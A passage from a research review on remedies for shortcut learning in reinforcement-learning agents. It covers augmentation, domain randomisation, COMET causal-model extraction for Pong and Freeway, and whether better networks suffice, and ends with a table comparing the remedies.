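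Some methods might even preserve the shortcut. According to *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026), the TLDA method identifies the pixels that matter for the task by how sensitive the network is to them, and alters only the others. If an agent already relied on the opponent's paddle, TLDA would probably treat the paddle's pixels as relevant and leave them unchanged.

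Augmentation can be very effective against misleading appearances. *Augmentron* (2026) replaced half of a real robot's training data with altered images. With distracting objects in the scene, the robot's success rate over three tasks rose from 18.0 to 45.3 per cent, and after a shift of the workspace it rose from 50.7 to 67.3 per cent. It also rose from 66.7 to 76.7 per cent in the original conditions, so part of the benefit did not come from handling new distractions better.

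Someone still has to decide what to vary in training. In one training set from *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025), the robot handled a banana only on a yellow tablecloth, filmed from the left, and a watermelon only without a tablecloth, filmed from the right. Randomising the tablecloth would leave the camera angle as a cue. In an agricultural robot study, *Task-Relevant and Irrelevant Region-Aware Augmentation for Generalizable Vision-Based Imitation Learning* (2026), people manually chose the relevant part of the image and the changes to make there.

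Domain randomisation can go further than augmentation by varying the environment itself, including friction, delays or motor strength. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that it gives no guarantee outside the range of the training conditions, and that too wide a range can make a robot overcautious and imprecise. In simulated control tasks, *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found that a narrow range often improved performance under changed physics, but widening it further could reduce the gain, and the best range depended on the task and the algorithm. Randomising everything in the hope of breaking the right correlation can therefore reduce performance.

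For Atari, the direct experiment would be to train agents on ordinary Pong with a small share of games against a stopped opponent. Blüml and colleagues describe domain randomisation as a partial defence, and *JAXtari* proposes training across variations and makes it possible with little compute. But both studies tested agents trained only on the original games.

### COMET: learning what moves what

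Causal models approach the problem from the other side. If a program could work out that the opponent moves because the ball does, an agent might not need hundreds of altered games to tell them apart. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, try to extract this knowledge with COMET (Causal Object-centric Model Extraction Tool), which works as follows:

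1. A person or a policy plays the game, while a program records the images, the actions and the console's memory.
2. An object extractor finds the objects and their properties in each frame.
3. Symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data, links each property to a memory cell. It might find that the ball's height is the value of one cell minus 14.
4. The same search looks for a formula that predicts the cell's next value, and for the conditions under which the value changes. The ball's next height, for example, is its current height plus the value of a second cell.
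5. COMET adds any new cell in the formula to its list and repeats step 4 until every cell on the list has an explanation.
6. A language model, GPT-4o in their tests, names the cells. It correctly identified the second cell in the example as the ball's vertical speed.

The causes of a quantity are then the cells in its formula. Each formula predicts the next value from current ones, so the order in time determines the direction of causation. The ball's current height and speed usually give its next height exactly, while the opponent's height predicts it well but only approximately. This is probably why COMET can leave the opponent out of the formula here. With noisy positions from a learned extractor, no formula would fit exactly and the choice would be harder.

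For Pong, COMET finds the correct direction of the relation but the wrong rule. The real opponent compares its height with the ball's and moves towards the ball. In COMET's rule, the opponent moves at the ball's vertical speed. (One sentence in the paper attributes this speed to the player, but the explanation that follows is about the opponent.) The two rules agree in the vast majority of frames, and COMET's search favours the simpler one.

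The difference appears when the opponent is out of position. Suppose the opponent is at vertical position 94 and the ball is far below it at 150, but rising by 2 pixels per step. The real opponent moves down to meet the ball, while COMET's opponent moves up. COMET is meant to find true causes, but it learned a shortcut for the usual reason that a simpler rule fitted the data almost as well.

Dillies and colleagues suggest two corrections. COMET could intervene, for example by changing the ball's speed in memory and checking whether the opponent's movement changes with it, or a language model could pick the more plausible rule. The researchers made some interventions by hand to check their models, but COMET does not yet intervene on its own.

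Their other test was Freeway, where COMET correctly found that some cars move at every step and others only every third or fourth frame. Its model also included an irrelevant memory cell, which stays at −1 throughout play and supplied a constant that the formula needed. COMET built each model from a single game of about 8,000 steps, played by a person. Dillies and colleagues write that such models reduce the danger of shortcuts, but they did not train an agent on either model.

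### From a causal model to an agent

Even a perfect model would not remove the shortcut by itself. If an agent practises inside an exact copy of Pong, the opponent still follows the ball, so the agent can learn to watch either the ball or the opponent. To avoid the shortcut, the agent would have to use the model to predict where the ball will go and move its paddle there. The formula for the ball's flight stays correct when the opponent stops moving, so the agent should still return the shot.

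*PoE-World* (2025) comes closer to this. Its models consist of many small programs, learned from a demonstration, that predict how objects move. An agent can use these models to plan. For Pong and the exploration game Montezuma's Revenge, the models carried over to new levels and variations without further learning. They too start from the output of an object detector, so extraction errors remain a separate problem.

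*Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) did train agents with another causal method, including on CoinRun. The agents learned on 500 levels, then moved to harder ones, where the model represented new enemies that other methods missed. But the researchers kept the standard CoinRun settings, which put the coin at the far right, so an agent that only ran right would also have passed this test.

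### Would a better network be enough?

A better network might learn the right cue without any of these remedies. The best evidence for this is IMPALA, which stayed above expert human level on average across the HackAtari variations, although it lost more than half its performance in most of the games people also played.

Experiments on CoinRun suggest that IMPALA's resistance to shortcuts does not come from its network. Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train IMPALA's network without its memory component, and their agents still ran past the coin. Shah and colleagues got the same result when they trained ten agents with another algorithm and a similar type of network that had memory. IMPALA's own training method could still make a difference, as Blüml and colleagues think, but none of these experiments isolates its effect.

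A more basic problem is that researchers can't easily predict which of two cues a network will follow when both earn the same reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, following colour over shape. Brown and Young, who also used convolutional networks and PPO in mazes, found that shape usually mattered more than colour. A larger network might favour the intended cue more often, but researchers would still need to test it on altered games to find out.

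### What each remedy requires

The remedies differ mainly in how much someone has to know before training:

| Remedy | What someone has to know or supply | Shortcuts it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Object extraction | Which objects matter and how to find them | Colours, backgrounds and anything else it discards |
| Deleting a concept | The misleading cue | That cue, if the agent can play without it |
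| Image augmentation | Which visual changes are irrelevant | Misleading appearances |
| Varied games | Which correlation to break, or a generator that breaks it by chance | Those that the variations break often enough |
| Regret-based selection | A generator that sometimes breaks the correlation, and a correct reward | Those that the variations break only rarely |
| Causal model | Accurate object states, and for COMET the game's memory | Possibly those between objects, if the agent plans with the model |
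| Different network | Nothing | Unpredictable |

Causal models and varied training might work better together than separately, because each formula that links one object's movement to another's identifies a correlation that training could break. In Pong, COMET's model links the opponent's movement to the ball's, so training could cut that link in a few per cent of the games. The model's rule for the opponent's speed is wrong, but that would hardly matter, because cutting the link only requires knowing that it exists. A scene with 20 objects has up to 380 such links, counting both directions, but regret-based selection could concentrate training on the few whose removal makes the agent fail.
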